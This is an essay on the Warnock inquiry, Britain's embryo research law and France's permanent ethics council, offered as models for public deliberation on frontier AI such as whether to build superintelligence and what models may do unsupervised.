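# National bioethics consultations as a model for public deliberation on advanced AI

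## What a national bioethics consultation is, and what is asked of it for AI

A national bioethics consultation is an organised process in which experts, interest groups and citizens give their views on a question about medicine or the life sciences before a parliament makes law on it. The practice dates from the 1970s, when biologists were learning to manipulate genes, eggs, sperm and embryos faster than legislators could keep up. The United States created a national commission by statute in 1974. Britain opened an inquiry in 1982 under the philosopher Mary Warnock, and France set up a permanent ethics council in 1983. *Taking stock of the availability and functions of National Ethics Committees worldwide* (Hummel, Adam and colleagues, 2021) counted 124 such bodies in 100 countries.

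In 2026, politicians in London and Washington proposed something similar for advanced artificial intelligence. In January, Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, asked ministers to consider an equivalent of the Warnock inquiry, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of the British Parliament. She argued that the government's AI testers study what models do, but that nobody is working out what models should do. Her comparison depends on the Warnock inquiry having settled a question of that sort for embryos.

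### IVF and the embryo in the laboratory

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) treats infertility when sperm and egg cannot meet inside the body. A doctor removes eggs from the woman's ovaries, a biologist adds sperm in a culture dish, and once a fertilised egg has divided a few times, the doctor places the embryo in the uterus. The British scientist Robert Edwards first fertilised a human egg this way in 1969, but the egg divided only once. Working with the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe, he switched to eggs that had already matured in the ovary, and these grew into eight-cell embryos. The Medical Research Council declined to keep funding the work, and several religious leaders, ethicists and scientists wanted it stopped, but a private donation allowed it to continue (Nobel Assembly, 2010). On 25 July 1978 Lesley Brown gave birth to Louise Brown, the first child conceived by IVF. *Total IVF births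 soar to more than 13 million* (Lyne, 2025) reports an estimate of 13 to 17 million IVF births by 2024.

IVF became an ordinary treatment. The harder dispute was over leftover embryos that nobody was going to implant. Researchers wanted to study them to learn about miscarriage and birth defects and to improve IVF, but the studies destroyed the embryos.

Medical ethics had a good deal of common ground by then. In 1979 the American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress reduced it to four principles: respect for the patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. But these principles are about how to treat somebody, and they don't settle whether an eight-cell embryo is somebody. People who would have agreed about almost any hospital case disagreed about that. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* describes the range of views. Some hold that an embryo has the same moral status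 as any other human being because it is a human life or could become one. Others see a cluster of cells with none of the capacities on which moral status rests. Gradualists hold a view in between, that the embryo acquires status as it develops. Cavaliere (2017), in *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, notes that some opponents of embryo research argued on secular rather than religious grounds, from the embryo's potential to become a person, and that defenders granted the potential but replied that a potential person is not an actual one.

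In *Moral Thinking and Government Policy*, Warnock (1985) explains why her committee came to think that better science could not settle whether to allow embryo research. Asking when life begins doesn't help, because eggs and sperm are also alive and human. Any answer to whether the embryo is a person already contains a value judgement, even though the question sounds factual, because "person" is a status that law or morality confers. Edwards argued on utilitarian grounds that research is right because embryos feel no pain and the benefits are large. Warnock objected that the same reasoning would let a scientist keep embryos alive for weeks under anaesthetic, which no one would tolerate. The committee had to choose between controlled research and none, and Warnock wrote that between those "there is no halfway." Cavaliere describes the time limit that Britain adopted as a compromise, and politically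 it was one, but it offers very little to someone who thinks the embryo matters morally from fertilisation.

Society could have left the matter to individual conscience, since nobody has to use donor sperm. On Warnock's account, research was different because public money paid for so much of it and because nearly everyone wanted a law, the public to be sure that nothing dreadful was going on in laboratories, and the scientists to work without the threat of private prosecution. A statute has to give everybody the same answer even when moral opinion is divided, so the job was to find a rule that a sizeable part of the country would live under despite thinking it wrong. Lord Glenarthur, a health minister, told the House of Lords that the issues had come to seem wider than medical ethics and fit for society as a whole to scrutinise (Hansard, 1984).

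### Four kinds of body

The simplest instrument is the one-off inquiry. Ministers pick a chair and members, give them a question, and dissolve the group when it reports. The members can concentrate on the question and have no institution of their own to protect, but once they disband, nobody is left to ask what became of their advice. A House of Lords committee that examined British public inquiries in general raised this problem in 2024. Its notice, published as Wired-Gov's *Parliamentary Committees and Public Enquiries*, points out that government need not act on a report or give reasons for rejecting it, and that inquiries cannot pursue the matter because "the moment they report, they cease to exist." The UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* concedes that earlier governments did not report well enough on whether they had carried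 out recommendations they had accepted. The committee was concerned with inquiries that look for mistakes and culprits, but an ethics inquiry dissolves in the same way.

A permanent council can return to a subject when the science changes, and its members gain experience. Köhler, Reis and Saxena (2020), in *A survey of national ethics and bioethics committees*, think it reasonable to assume that such councils are more consistent and accountable than ad hoc commissions, but their survey of 87 national committees gives reason for caution. The median committee issued two reports or opinions a year, and 21 made no recommendations to their governments in 2017. Governments appointed the members of 61 committees, and only 35 committees had no worries about their independence. The committees were describing themselves, so the true picture may be worse. Hummel and colleagues classed only 50 of the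 124 bodies in the worldwide count as general bioethics committees, and 41 as committees that mainly review individual research projects.

Both of these are small groups of appointed people, whereas anyone can take part in an open national consultation. The best-developed example is France's estates-general of bioethics, which the law requires before any reform of the bioethics legislation and at least every five years. France's permanent council, the national consultative ethics committee (CCNE), runs it. In 2026 about 20,000 people attended some 330 local events, and the council heard 118 organisations. The resulting synthesis report, CCNE's *États généraux de la bioéthique 2026* (2026), sets out what participants argued without giving the council's own position. The council gives its position in a separate numbered opinion (*avis*), and neither text binds parliament.

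The weakness of an open consultation is that its participants are self-selected. Warnock observed that the more certain people are of their moral views, the more vocal they tend to be, so an inquiry can easily mistake the views of the most committed for those of the public. The CCNE answers that the estates-general is not an opinion poll and exists to collect arguments, including those of minorities. That defence is fair as long as nobody later cites the turnout as evidence of what the country wants.

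Organisers try to get round the problem by selecting people by lot. They draw names at random, usually with quotas for things like age, sex, occupation and region, so that the panel roughly resembles the population, and then give its members information and time. The citizens' committee of the 2026 estates-general had thirty members and met for three sessions of three days, the first mostly spent learning the subject. The state's Economic, Social and Environmental Council ran it independently of the CCNE. The thirty were drawn from among volunteers, so the committee was still partly self-selected. It was also too small to measure public opinion, since even a perfectly random sample of thirty would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way on a yes-or-no question. But a panel like this can show what people with no special expertise conclude after nine days to think.

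### From mandate to regulator

All four kinds of body give advice, and the process of turning that advice into an enforced rule can fail at several steps.

A consultation starts with a mandate, and its wording matters because it sets what the body will consider. The Warnock inquiry's terms covered the social, ethical and legal implications of new work in human fertilisation and embryology. They excluded abortion, a closely related question, and Warnock thought the committee would have wasted its very short time by taking it up. Next the body gathers evidence, in writing or at hearings, and writes its report. A good committee is already considering at this stage what will happen to its recommendations. Warnock saw no use in recommending anything that Parliament would never pass or that nobody could enforce, which some members found hard to accept.

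The report then goes to a minister, and the government can adopt it, reject it, consult again or do nothing. Asked who the committee were to dictate what the law should permit, Warnock replied that "we did not dictate, we advised." Three months after the Warnock report came out, Glenarthur told the Lords that he had no decisions to announce and that the government was still collecting comments. At that point the report's proposed limits on research had no legal force.

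Once a rule is in statute, a court can punish someone for breaking it. But without a regulator, enforcement depends on the police happening to learn what goes on inside a laboratory. The final step is therefore to create a regulator, which can require an application before the work begins, attach conditions to a licence, send inspectors and withdraw permission. The Warnock report recommended such a body, with lay members as well as scientists and doctors. It also recommended a separate criminal offence for the most serious breach.

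Legal follow-through means the whole path from advice to enforceable rule, and it tends to be slow. Britain took eight years to go from mandate to statute. In France, more than ten years passed between the creation of the CCNE and the first bioethics laws.

### Frontier AI and the decisions at issue

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, covers general-purpose systems. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary from a digital-policy project, describes these as models that can perform a wide range of tasks. As of December 2026, the leading developers are three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their models can hold conversations, write text, write and run computer code, and carry out long tasks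 with little supervision.

Three decisions about these systems come up as candidates for public deliberation, and they differ a good deal in shape.

One question is whether anyone should build superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In the January 2026 debate, Lord Fairfax wanted Britain to forbid it at home and champion an international ban. Lord Goldsmith wanted the prohibition to last until someone knows how to control such a system. As with the embryo question, a society either permits the thing or does not. But human embryos already existed in laboratories when Warnock's committee met, whereas superintelligence is a forecast. Baroness Bennett doubted in the same debate that language models would reach human level, while the minister, Lord Leong, noted that some experts expected that by 2030. Citizens on a panel would have to weigh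 that forecast before they considered the values involved.

A second decision is what models may do unsupervised. Lord Clement-Jones told the Lords about a cyber-espionage campaign, detected by Anthropic in September 2025, that used AI able to act on its own. Baroness Kidron cited a £240 million defence contract with the software company Palantir for support in "critical operational decision-making." Many compromises are possible. A law could let a model book appointments alone, require a human signature on a medical decision and ban some military uses. Deliberation might well go better on a question like this because no side has to lose everything.

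The remaining question, who may stop a release, is more about regulation than ethics. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 frontier models by January 2026, and Leong said its findings were helping to strengthen safeguards. But the government preferred to regulate most AI where it is used, such as in hospitals or banks. Clement-Jones asked whether that gave the developers of general models a free pass, and Leong answered that the government was still working out at which level to regulate. Leong also acknowledged that American companies are the main providers of frontier models, which limits what any British body could stop. Some in the industry want others to share in these decisions. Baroness Cass quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying it would be a failure if the companies made all the judgement calls themselves.

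### Three tests

The success of a consultation, whether on embryos or AI, depends on who is heard, what becomes law and whether the rule lasts.

Attendance figures are only partial evidence of who was heard, because an inquiry may receive hundreds of letters and ignore them. It also matters who chose the participants, who set the agenda, and whether a reader can trace any of the participants' arguments in the outcome.

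We can see which advice became law by comparing it with the statute and checking, for example, whether the statute includes the regulator it recommended. Köhler and colleagues likewise judge a committee's success by its influence on policy and legislation, as well as its output and its contribution to public education. They admit that influence is much harder to measure than the number of reports. Even when a law matches the advice, parliament would sometimes have passed it anyway.

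Durability is the easiest of the three to misread, because a rule's age is stronger evidence of durability once somebody has both the means and a reason to break it. In the 1984 debate, Lord Winstanley, a doctor, feared that any statute on such a fast-moving subject might be out of date by the time it passed. Forty-one years later, Harding cited the 14-day rule, which forbids keeping a human embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days of development, as proof of the opposite because it had lasted forty years. The rule had lasted that long, but until 2016, as Cavaliere records, scientists could sustain an embryo in the laboratory for only about seven days. For its first quarter-century in law, the limit therefore forbade something that no laboratory could do.

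## Britain, 1978 to 1991: the Warnock inquiry and the embryo research law

No country had a law on human embryos in the laboratory when Louise Brown was born in July 1978. Newspapers around the world celebrated her birth, but many people also vaguely feared what scientists might be doing with embryos in private. Supporters of the anti-abortion groups LIFE and the Society for the Protection of Unborn Children saw IVF as immoral in the same way as abortion and contraception, and conservative campaigners hoped that a law on assisted conception would help them overturn the Abortion Act of 1967 (Franklin 2019, *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*).

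Ministers took four years to act, setting up the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology in July 1982, the same month that Lady Saltoun asked for an inquiry in the House of Lords. According to the Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* (2022), the committee had sixteen members, nine men and seven women. They included obstetricians, a neurologist, a barrister, a theologian and a social worker. Anne McLaren, who studied the development of mouse embryos, was the senior scientist.

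Mary Warnock, an Oxford philosopher, had already chaired a government inquiry into the education of disabled children, and she headed the Home Office's advisory committee on animal experiments. She had no stake in IVF. The historian Duncan Wilson, in *The Making of British Bioethics* (2014), connects her rise with a wider political change, in which governments stopped trusting professions to regulate themselves and looked for outsiders to oversee them.

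Nobody expected that being a philosopher would give Warnock the right answer, and she rejected the idea herself. The philosophers Peter Singer and Deane Wells had proposed that ethics committees should consist of ethical experts, meaning people who reason well, know the main moral theories and can learn the relevant facts. Warnock replied that the only point of calling such people experts would be to make everyone else accept their conclusions, and that on matters of birth and death nobody would. She thought a philosopher was useful for working out what the question was, "though often very tiresome for the members." She didn't think there was a satisfactory answer to why ministers had picked those sixteen people rather than others.

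### What the committee heard

The committee asked for evidence from as many organisations as it could reach. Nearly 300 organisations and individuals working in the field replied, 21 of them in person, and members of the public sent another 695 letters and submissions. Hammond-Browning (2015), in *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence*, went through the organisations' papers in the House of Commons library and found 97 that dealt with embryo research. No position had a majority in this sample: 33 supported the research, 36 opposed it, and 28 took no clear position. The sample is incomplete because the health minister Kenneth Clarke had promised to put evidence in the library only where the organisation agreed (Hansard, 1985).

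Not all opponents of embryo research were religious. The law faculty at Southampton University called fertilisation the start of meaningful life and wanted experiments banned. The Royal College of General Practitioners argued that an embryo cannot consent to research and that its genetic parents are too emotionally vulnerable to consent for it. The National Children's Home, a charity, worried that scientists who began by removing genetic disorders would go on to alter intelligence. Three Protestant churches could accept an experiment only if it helped the embryo itself, which would then go into the womb. This condition would have stopped nearly all research. Hammond-Browning points out that scientists could never have learned how to help one embryo without first experimenting on others.

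Supporters of embryo research wrote mostly about its expected benefits. Birmingham University expected the work to help women who miscarried, and Leeds wanted treatments for infertility and inherited disease. Supporters said much less than opponents about the moral status of the embryo. Many also asked for a time limit, and their suggestions ranged from implantation in the womb to 21 days.

The letters from the public were far less evenly balanced. Franklin found a tally that civil servants prepared for the committee in November 1983. Eight correspondents had written in support of IVF, 123 against IVF or surrogacy, and 284 against experiments on embryos. The committee would have recommended a ban if it had decided by counting letters.

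### Why fourteen days

Fifteen of the committee's sixteen members met on 9 November 1983 and spent the whole day discussing embryo research. Franklin reconstructs the meeting from Health Department files opened to researchers in 2016. The committee's secretariat of civil servants had listed eleven questions, including whether to allow research at all, whose consent a scientist would need, and whether to have a licensing body. They offered three possible time limits for research: five or six days after fertilisation, when the embryo begins to implant; eleven or twelve days, when it finishes implanting; or fourteen days.

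They also warned that most of the limits under discussion were based on how long a scientist could keep an embryo alive in a dish, so a breakthrough in technique could remove the reason for them. A lasting limit needed a justification based on the embryo itself, so the committee turned to biology.

A fertilised egg divides into two cells, then four, then eight, and at first each cell could still become a complete embryo. By about the fifth day the cells have formed a hollow ball, the blastocyst, and begun to specialise. The outer cells will become the placenta and membranes, and only a small cluster on the inside can become the fetus. While the blastocyst implants, this cluster flattens into a disc, and at around two weeks a line called the primitive streak appears along it, marking where the axis of the body will be. Before then the disc can still split and produce identical twins, and there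 is no trace of a nervous system.

These facts gave the committee several reasons to draw the line at the appearance of the primitive streak. Most of what a scientist destroys before then would never have been part of a baby. At that stage one embryo can still become two, so it is odd to call it an individual person, and it cannot feel anything. McLaren explained the biology to the committee in a discussion paper that nobody has since been able to find, but the secretariat's surviving papers contain the same reasoning. They also include a diagram of twelve steps, four of which concern the disc.

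Franklin also noticed a change of vocabulary in those papers. At its first meeting the committee had agreed to call the organism an embryo from fertilisation until the end of the eighth week. A long, clumsy parenthesis in one of the autumn papers, apparently added late, introduced a "pre-embryonic period" and reserved the phrase "the embryo proper" for the small group of cells that becomes the fetus. The biology was accurate, but the new terms appeared just before the members had to decide, and they made one of the answers look natural. Fertilisation and implantation are also biological landmarks, and the committee couldn't work out which stage matters from biologists' descriptions of what happens at each one.

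The philosopher John Harris objected to using the primitive streak as the dividing line. He argued that if an embryo deserves protection because it could become a person, it deserves protection before the streak appears too, since it already has that potential. In his view, the streak shows only how many people the embryo might become. Opponents of all embryo research made the same point, although Harris was not one of them.

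Warnock rejected the argument from potential altogether. She argued that an embryo will become a person if somebody puts it in a womb and the pregnancy goes well, but that an unfertilised egg will also become one under the right conditions, and nobody mourns lost eggs. Her opponents replied that a researcher deliberately creates the embryo and then destroys it, which is different from a natural loss. Warnock thought the researcher's motive was good, and at that point neither side had any further argument that could persuade the other. She acknowledged that little theory supported the fourteen-day limit. The benefits of research were a utilitarian reason for allowing it, but she described the decision to stop at fourteen days as intuitive "and, perhaps, sentimental." I don't think a stricter philosopher would have done better, since any stopping point depends on somebody's judgement about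 when an embryo begins to matter morally.

The committee still needed a limit that an inspector could check. Embryos develop at different speeds, and two biologists might disagree about whether the primitive streak had appeared, but a laboratory can record the date of fertilisation. BioNews' *The Warnock Report and the 14 day rule* credits Warnock with insisting on a number of days for this reason. (The charity that publishes BioNews grew out of the campaign for embryo research.) BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her as saying that "everyone can count up to 14." A limit in days meant that people who disagreed completely about the moral status of an embryo could still agree on whether a laboratory had broken the rule.

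Others had proposed the fourteen-day limit before the Warnock committee did. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* traces the rule to an American advisory board as well as to Warnock, and Hammond-Browning found that British groups endorsed fourteen days in 1983 because the Medical Research Council, which funds medical science, had already proposed it. The committee added a recommendation to make the limit part of the criminal law.

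Some supporters of research disliked having the limit fixed in statute. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists wanted ministers to be able to adjust it without a new statute. The British humanists thought any legal limit would be a mistake. They argued that a limit on work scientists could already do would obstruct legitimate research, while a limit beyond what they could yet do would be irrelevant for now and based on ignorance of what later research might need. The 14-day rule was initially of the second kind, because scientists could not yet keep embryos alive in the laboratory for that long.

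### The signed dissents

The government published the report on 18 July 1984 (Hansard, 1984). Three groups of members signed formal dissents, one on surrogacy and two on embryo research.

All sixteen committee members agreed that the embryo should have some protection in law. Three thought this ruled out research entirely, because it was wrong to create something that could become a person and then deliberately destroy it. Another four accepted research on embryos left over from IVF but opposed creating embryos for it. The committee therefore split thirteen to three on whether to allow any research, and nine to seven on whether scientists could make embryos to study them.

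People began to forget the committee's divisions almost at once. According to Hansard, Lord Ennals told the Lords in October 1984 that the committee had agreed unanimously on 63 recommendations, which is hard to reconcile with the dissents on two of its main subjects. Warnock never claimed unanimity. She thought ministers had probably hoped for a single clear view, but that the committee was right not to give them one, because the country was divided and a unanimous committee would not have represented it.

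The dissents did little to satisfy opponents outside the committee. LIFE called the report's treatment of their case "inadequate to the point of dishonesty" and the dissenting members weak-kneed. Among academic critics, the philosopher Michael Lockwood found most of the recommendations sensible but of little philosophical interest, and Harris thought the committee had evaded the question of what an embryo is by going straight to how people should treat it. Hammond-Browning replies that a committee told to define the embryo's moral status might never have reported. A definition would also have affected abortion, which ministers had told the committee to leave alone.

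### Six years to a statute

Nearly everyone disliked commercial surrogacy, and in July 1985, a year after the report was published, Parliament banned agencies that arranged surrogate pregnancies for profit. *Warnock Report (1984)* (Horsey, 2017) attributes two laws to the inquiry: this ban and the law on embryo research, which took until 1990. Parliament acted sooner on surrogacy agencies because it already agreed with the committee about them, and the quality of the committee's work on the two subjects had little to do with the difference.

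Ministers invited comments on the report until the end of 1984. Clarke gave the results the following April, in a written answer in Hansard (1985). Of the 171 organisations that mentioned the research proposals, 99 were broadly in favour and 72 against. Individuals had sent more than 4,000 letters, nearly all expressing concern about research. Hammond-Browning's count of the later responses has more organisations against than in favour, but her categories add up to 159 while she gives the total as 101, so Clarke's figures are safer to use. The small Ecology party was the only political party to respond, and it was against research.

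By then the opponents of embryo research had their own bill. The Unborn Children (Protection) Bill, introduced by Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist MP and former Conservative minister, would have allowed doctors to create an embryo outside the body only to help a particular woman have a child. On the morning of the debate, 15 February 1985, an MP presented a petition from 1,076 people in Kettering who wanted Parliament to protect embryos, one of the petitions recorded in Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1985). The Commons then backed the bill by 238 votes to 66. A week later, the Spectator's *Notes* (1985) concluded that the vote had probably destroyed any chance of a comprehensive law based on the Warnock report.

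But a private member's bill needs time as well as votes, and the government controls most of the time. The Spectator's *Save Life and the Bill* (1985) reported that the Chief Whip and the Leader of the House had voted for Powell, while most of the Cabinet had abstained. Ministers were too divided to help him. On 7 June the Conservative MP Andrew Bowden tried to get the bill extra time with a motion. The Labour MP Dennis Skinner used up much of the sitting on a by-election. Hansard (1985) records that Bowden rose at 2.15 pm, fifteen minutes before the end of the day's main business, and the bill failed. When Ken Hargreaves brought in a successor in 1986, Hansard records him complaining, with some justice, that "the will of Parliament is thwarted by the minority." Embryo research stayed legal in 1985 because its defenders were better at procedure, and the Warnock report had very little to do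 with it.

The vote frightened scientists into organising. In 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority, with lay members as well as doctors and scientists. It inspected IVF clinics, approved research projects one at a time and applied the 14-day limit. It had no legal power, but supporters of embryo research could cite it when opponents said nobody was watching the laboratories. It also tested a licensing system before Parliament voted on one. In 1989 it renamed itself the Interim Licensing Authority, to hint to ministers that a permanent statutory body should replace it.

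Scientists, doctors, patients and sympathetic MPs also founded a campaign group called Progress in late 1985. The sociologist Michael Mulkay, whose book *The Embryo Research Debate* (1997) is the main study of these years, found that supporters of research shifted the argument towards genetic disease. Speakers hardly mentioned it in the first debates, but it was often the central topic in the later ones. Opponents found it hard to use a theory of personhood to answer parents who had lost children to inherited disorders. One MP had hinted at this argument in November 1984, when he said in the Commons that he would not tell people born with disabilities that he had voted to make their condition more likely (Hansard, 1984). Supporters also took up the word "pre-embryo" for the first fourteen days. Opponents regarded the word as a trick, and it doesn't appear in the Act.

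The government still did not want to choose a side. Its white paper of November 1987 set out a complete scheme for regulating fertility clinics but offered Parliament two alternative clauses on embryo research, one making it a crime and the other permitting it under licence. This was cowardly in a way, but also sensible, because most MPs wanted the clinics regulated and the two clauses let them vote for that without settling the embryo question first.

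The bill reached the Lords in late 1989. Peers and MPs could vote on embryo research without following a party line, and on 8 February 1990 the Lords voted 234 to 80 to permit it. In April, Alan Handyside and colleagues at Hammersmith Hospital in London reported in the journal *Nature* the first pregnancies after genetic testing of embryos. The women were at risk of passing on diseases that affect boys, so the doctors had transferred only female embryos. On 23 April, four days after the article appeared, the Commons voted 364 to 193 to permit research.

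Mulkay attributes the reversal since 1985 to the scientists' unity and the growing disunity of their religious opponents. That is probably a large part of it, but the totals suggest that fewer MPs changed their minds than the results imply. Opponents of research fell from 238 to 193, while supporters rose from 66 to 364. Only about 300 MPs had voted on Powell's bill, because the vote was on a Friday, when many go back to their constituencies. A general election also took place between the two votes. Most of the new majority must have been members who had stayed away in 1985 or had not yet been elected, so the campaign seems to have worked more by mobilising people than by changing their minds.

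### What a licence required

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law on 1 November 1990, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) took over licensing on 1 August 1991. The Act banned anyone from creating, keeping or using a human embryo outside the body without a licence. Clinics also needed a licence to store eggs or sperm, or to treat patients with donated ones.

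A clinic had to name a "person responsible", who answered to the HFEA for its staff, equipment and practices. It had to offer patients counselling and obtain written consent from everyone whose eggs or sperm it used, including consent to what would happen to any embryos. Before treating a woman, it had to consider the welfare of the future child, "including the need of that child for a father." It kept records of donors, treatments and births and sent the details to a central register. The HFEA inspected clinics and could refuse, change or withdraw a licence. It also published a code of practice, so it could update detailed guidance without a new Act of Parliament.

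A research laboratory needed a separate licence for each project. The HFEA could grant one only for purposes listed in the Act, such as treating infertility or understanding miscarriage, and only if the scientists showed that they needed human embryos. Each licence lasted at most three years. No licence could allow anyone to keep an embryo after the primitive streak had appeared, and the Act treated the streak as having appeared by the end of fourteen days, even if it was not yet visible. Breaking that limit carried a sentence of up to ten years in prison, and working without a licence carried up to two.

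The Act also barred doctors and embryo researchers from chairing the HFEA and required at least half its members to come from outside those fields. It thus adopted the committee's proposals for a regulator, lay members and a separate criminal offence. It also allowed the creation of embryos for research, which the committee had backed by nine votes to seven. The majority had wanted to ban non-profit surrogacy agencies as well as commercial ones, but Parliament did not. Although ministers had kept abortion out of the inquiry's terms of reference, MPs used the same Act to set a 24-week limit for most abortions.

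Later lawyers have admired the design. Cave, in *The Warnock Report on Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984)*, thinks it has lasted well and offers a model for other ethically charged sciences. *The Legacy of the Warnock Report* (2021) is more reserved, calling the combination of licences, criminal penalties and codes of practice remarkably resilient but noting that the committee did not foresee a lucrative fertility industry or the acceptance of families without a father. Pressure on the 14-day limit came later. By 2024 the HFEA was recommending 28 days, according to BioNews' *NCOB director calls for modernisation of embryo and fertility research regulations*.

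### Whether the inquiry settled opinion

The Warnock report led to a durable law, but it seems to have sharpened opinion rather than brought the country to agreement. The evidence for this is thin. Hammond-Browning quotes 21 organisations that gave evidence before the report, seven of which wrote again afterwards. Three of the seven had changed position. The Royal College of General Practitioners moved from opposition to near neutrality and looked to the new licensing authority to deal with the ethics. The Presbyterian Church in Ireland and the Baptist Union, which had accepted research that helped the embryo itself, now rejected all research. Hammond-Browning attributes all three changes to a better understanding of the science. That explanation fits the doctors better than the Baptists, who wrote about a potential personhood given by God.

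Franklin calls the process "iterative settlement", meaning that people repeatedly restated the biology until enough of them could accept a law based on it. In exchange for permission to do research, scientists accepted close supervision and the threat of prison. Such a bargain can hold even if many people dislike it. Wilson likewise stresses that Warnock presented outside oversight as good for scientists, because it would protect the public trust their work depended on. Both accounts explain why researchers who might have resented a regulator campaigned for one.

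In *Designs on Nature* (2005), a comparison of Britain, Germany and the United States, Sheila Jasanoff argues that the 14-day line worked because it looked like both a fact of nature and a moral boundary, and because British political culture gives weight to the judgement of experienced people with a record of public service. If she is right, the committee's success depended partly on deference to such people, which might be weaker in another country or in Britain at another time.

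None of these scholars credits the report alone. In 1985, seven months after its publication, the Commons voted against its main conclusion by more than three to one. But the report provided a detailed scheme that was ready when the politics changed. Warnock had said she wanted only a law that some people would think too lax and others too strict but that everyone "would be prepared to consent" to. The 193 MPs who voted against embryo research in 1990 lost in a free vote after six years of argument, which gave them less reason to call the law illegitimate.

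It is more doubtful that the wider public was part of that consent. The committee heard from universities, churches, medical colleges and charities, but admitted in its report that it had received less evidence from minority and special interest groups than it wanted. Only one submission in Hammond-Browning's collection, from the Council of Reform and Liberal Rabbis, clearly set out the view that the majority adopted, that an embryo's value grows as it develops. The committee was entitled to prefer a good argument to a popular one, but it did not commission a representative survey or ask a group of ordinary citizens to deliberate on the question, so it could not know whether people who never write to inquiries would have found the rabbis' argument persuasive.

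Warnock did not simply count the letters, because committed people write more of them. She was less careful when the numbers supported her view. To show that the public opposed commercial surrogacy, she cited a questionnaire in the magazine *Woman*, whose respondents were also self-selected.

Most of the correspondents' views can no longer be recovered. Hammond-Browning could not find the 695 letters and submissions from the public, and when she returned to the Commons library in June 2014, most of the organisations' evidence had also gone missing.

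## France, 1982 to 2013: a permanent ethics council and laws with a review date

France, unlike Britain, chose a permanent council. The country's first IVF baby, Amandine, was born on 24 February 1982 in Clamart, outside Paris. When the gynaecologist René Frydman was later asked whether an ethics committee had reviewed the treatment, he answered that he and the biologist Jacques Testart had doubted that one would be useful. He said he was a doctor faced with a couple who had trouble conceiving.

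Within days of the birth, the research minister, Jean-Pierre Chevènement, wrote to Inserm, the national medical research institute. Inserm's ethics committee dated from 1974 and was made up of six hospital doctors and a research director, but it had left few traces. Chevènement wanted it to serve all the research bodies concerned and to include judges, members of the main spiritual traditions and users of medicine. The French council thus began as an enlarged version of an existing committee, which partly explains why it was permanent. *De l'éthique au droit* (Duée, Didier and Delfraissy, 2024) attributes the council's creation to political will. It is an insider account, since Delfraissy was the council's president when it was written.

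President François Mitterrand created the CCNE by decree on 23 February 1983. When he installed it that December, he said that science now often moves faster than people and that somebody had to try to remedy this. The council's first president, the doctor Jean Bernard, liked to say that it would have succeeded if France could do without it in twenty years.

### Who sits on the council

The council had 33 members at first and has 46 today. The President of the Republic appoints its president and picks five people from the "main philosophical and spiritual families", in practice Catholic, Protestant, Jewish, Muslim and freethinking. These five need not be clergy, and the President's choices announced in May 2025 included an essayist and a journalist (CCNE, 2025). Parliament, the highest courts and various ministers propose nineteen members for their competence and interest in ethics, and research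 institutions propose fifteen. Since 2021, six more members have come from associations of patients, disabled people, families and defenders of rights. Members speak only for themselves and do not answer to whoever proposed them.

Bernard was glad that the council was not representative. The historian Pierre Rosanvallon defends that view in CCNE's *Quarante ans de bioéthique en France* (2024), the proceedings of its fortieth anniversary, arguing that representatives arrive with positions everybody already knows, whereas people who speak for themselves can change their minds. The council then has authority in an old Roman sense, as a source of advice one would do well to follow. This works only if outsiders trust how members are chosen. After one round of appointments, the deputy Bompard complained in *Question écrite n° 39571* that the religious members had disappeared and that people close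 to the left had come in. Voters cannot remove a member they distrust, so the council depends heavily on the restraint of those who appoint its members.

A minister, the speaker of either chamber, a university or a research body can put a question to the council, which can also take one up itself. *Le Comité consultatif national d'éthique* (2002), a guide from the Paris public hospitals (AP-HP), describes the next steps. A working group studies the question, with outside experts if it wants them. A technical section of twelve members, eight of them from the research seats, then examines the file and decides whether it goes to the full council, which writes the final text. Under the rules in AP-HP's *Comité consultatif national d'éthique pour les sciences de la vie* (2003), the council meets in private with at least half its members present. Any member can demand a secret ballot, and the president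 has the casting vote. Outsiders can read the council's reasons.

A 2004 law gave the CCNE the title of independent authority. A 2017 law removed it on the ground that the council had influence but no power to decide or regulate.

### Eleven years from advice to law

By December 1986 the council had published opinions on prenatal diagnosis, embryo research, artificial reproduction, the use of fetal tissue and trials of new treatments. These had little effect, and the council complained to the prime minister, Jacques Chirac. He asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser, to work out what the law could do. In March 1988 a group under Guy Braibant recommended legislation.

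Parliament acted first on the least divisive subject, passing a law in 1988 to protect people who take part in medical research. The law drew partly on a 1984 CCNE opinion. Legislation on embryos and IVF took longer. Politicians hesitated over the number of problems, and some academic lawyers thought a statute unnecessary. In 1991 Noëlle Lenoir supported legislation in a further report to the prime minister. A first bill then passed one reading in the National Assembly, but the Senate ran out of time to discuss it. In 1993 the prime minister asked Jean-François Mattei whether to continue. Mattei replied that a law was urgent and should go further than the earlier drafts.

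Parliament passed three laws in July 1994, eleven years after the decree that created the council. One dealt with personal data in health research, another with respect for the human body, and the third with donation, assisted reproduction and prenatal diagnosis. Journalists named them the bioethics laws, though none had the word "ethics" in its title. An academic study, *Les États Généraux de la Bioéthique*, describes the laws as largely inspired by expert advice. But the CCNE's opinions became law only after the Conseil d'État, Lenoir and Mattei had each argued again for legislation.

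The law on the body added general principles to the civil code. They give primacy to the person and forbid any attack on human dignity. The body is inviolable, so a doctor may interfere with it only for a medical reason and, as a rule, with consent. Nobody can have a property right in the body, its parts or its products, which is why French donors give blood, organs, eggs and sperm without payment. The Constitutional Council, which can review a law before it takes effect, ruled that these principles protect human dignity and that dignity has constitutional rank.

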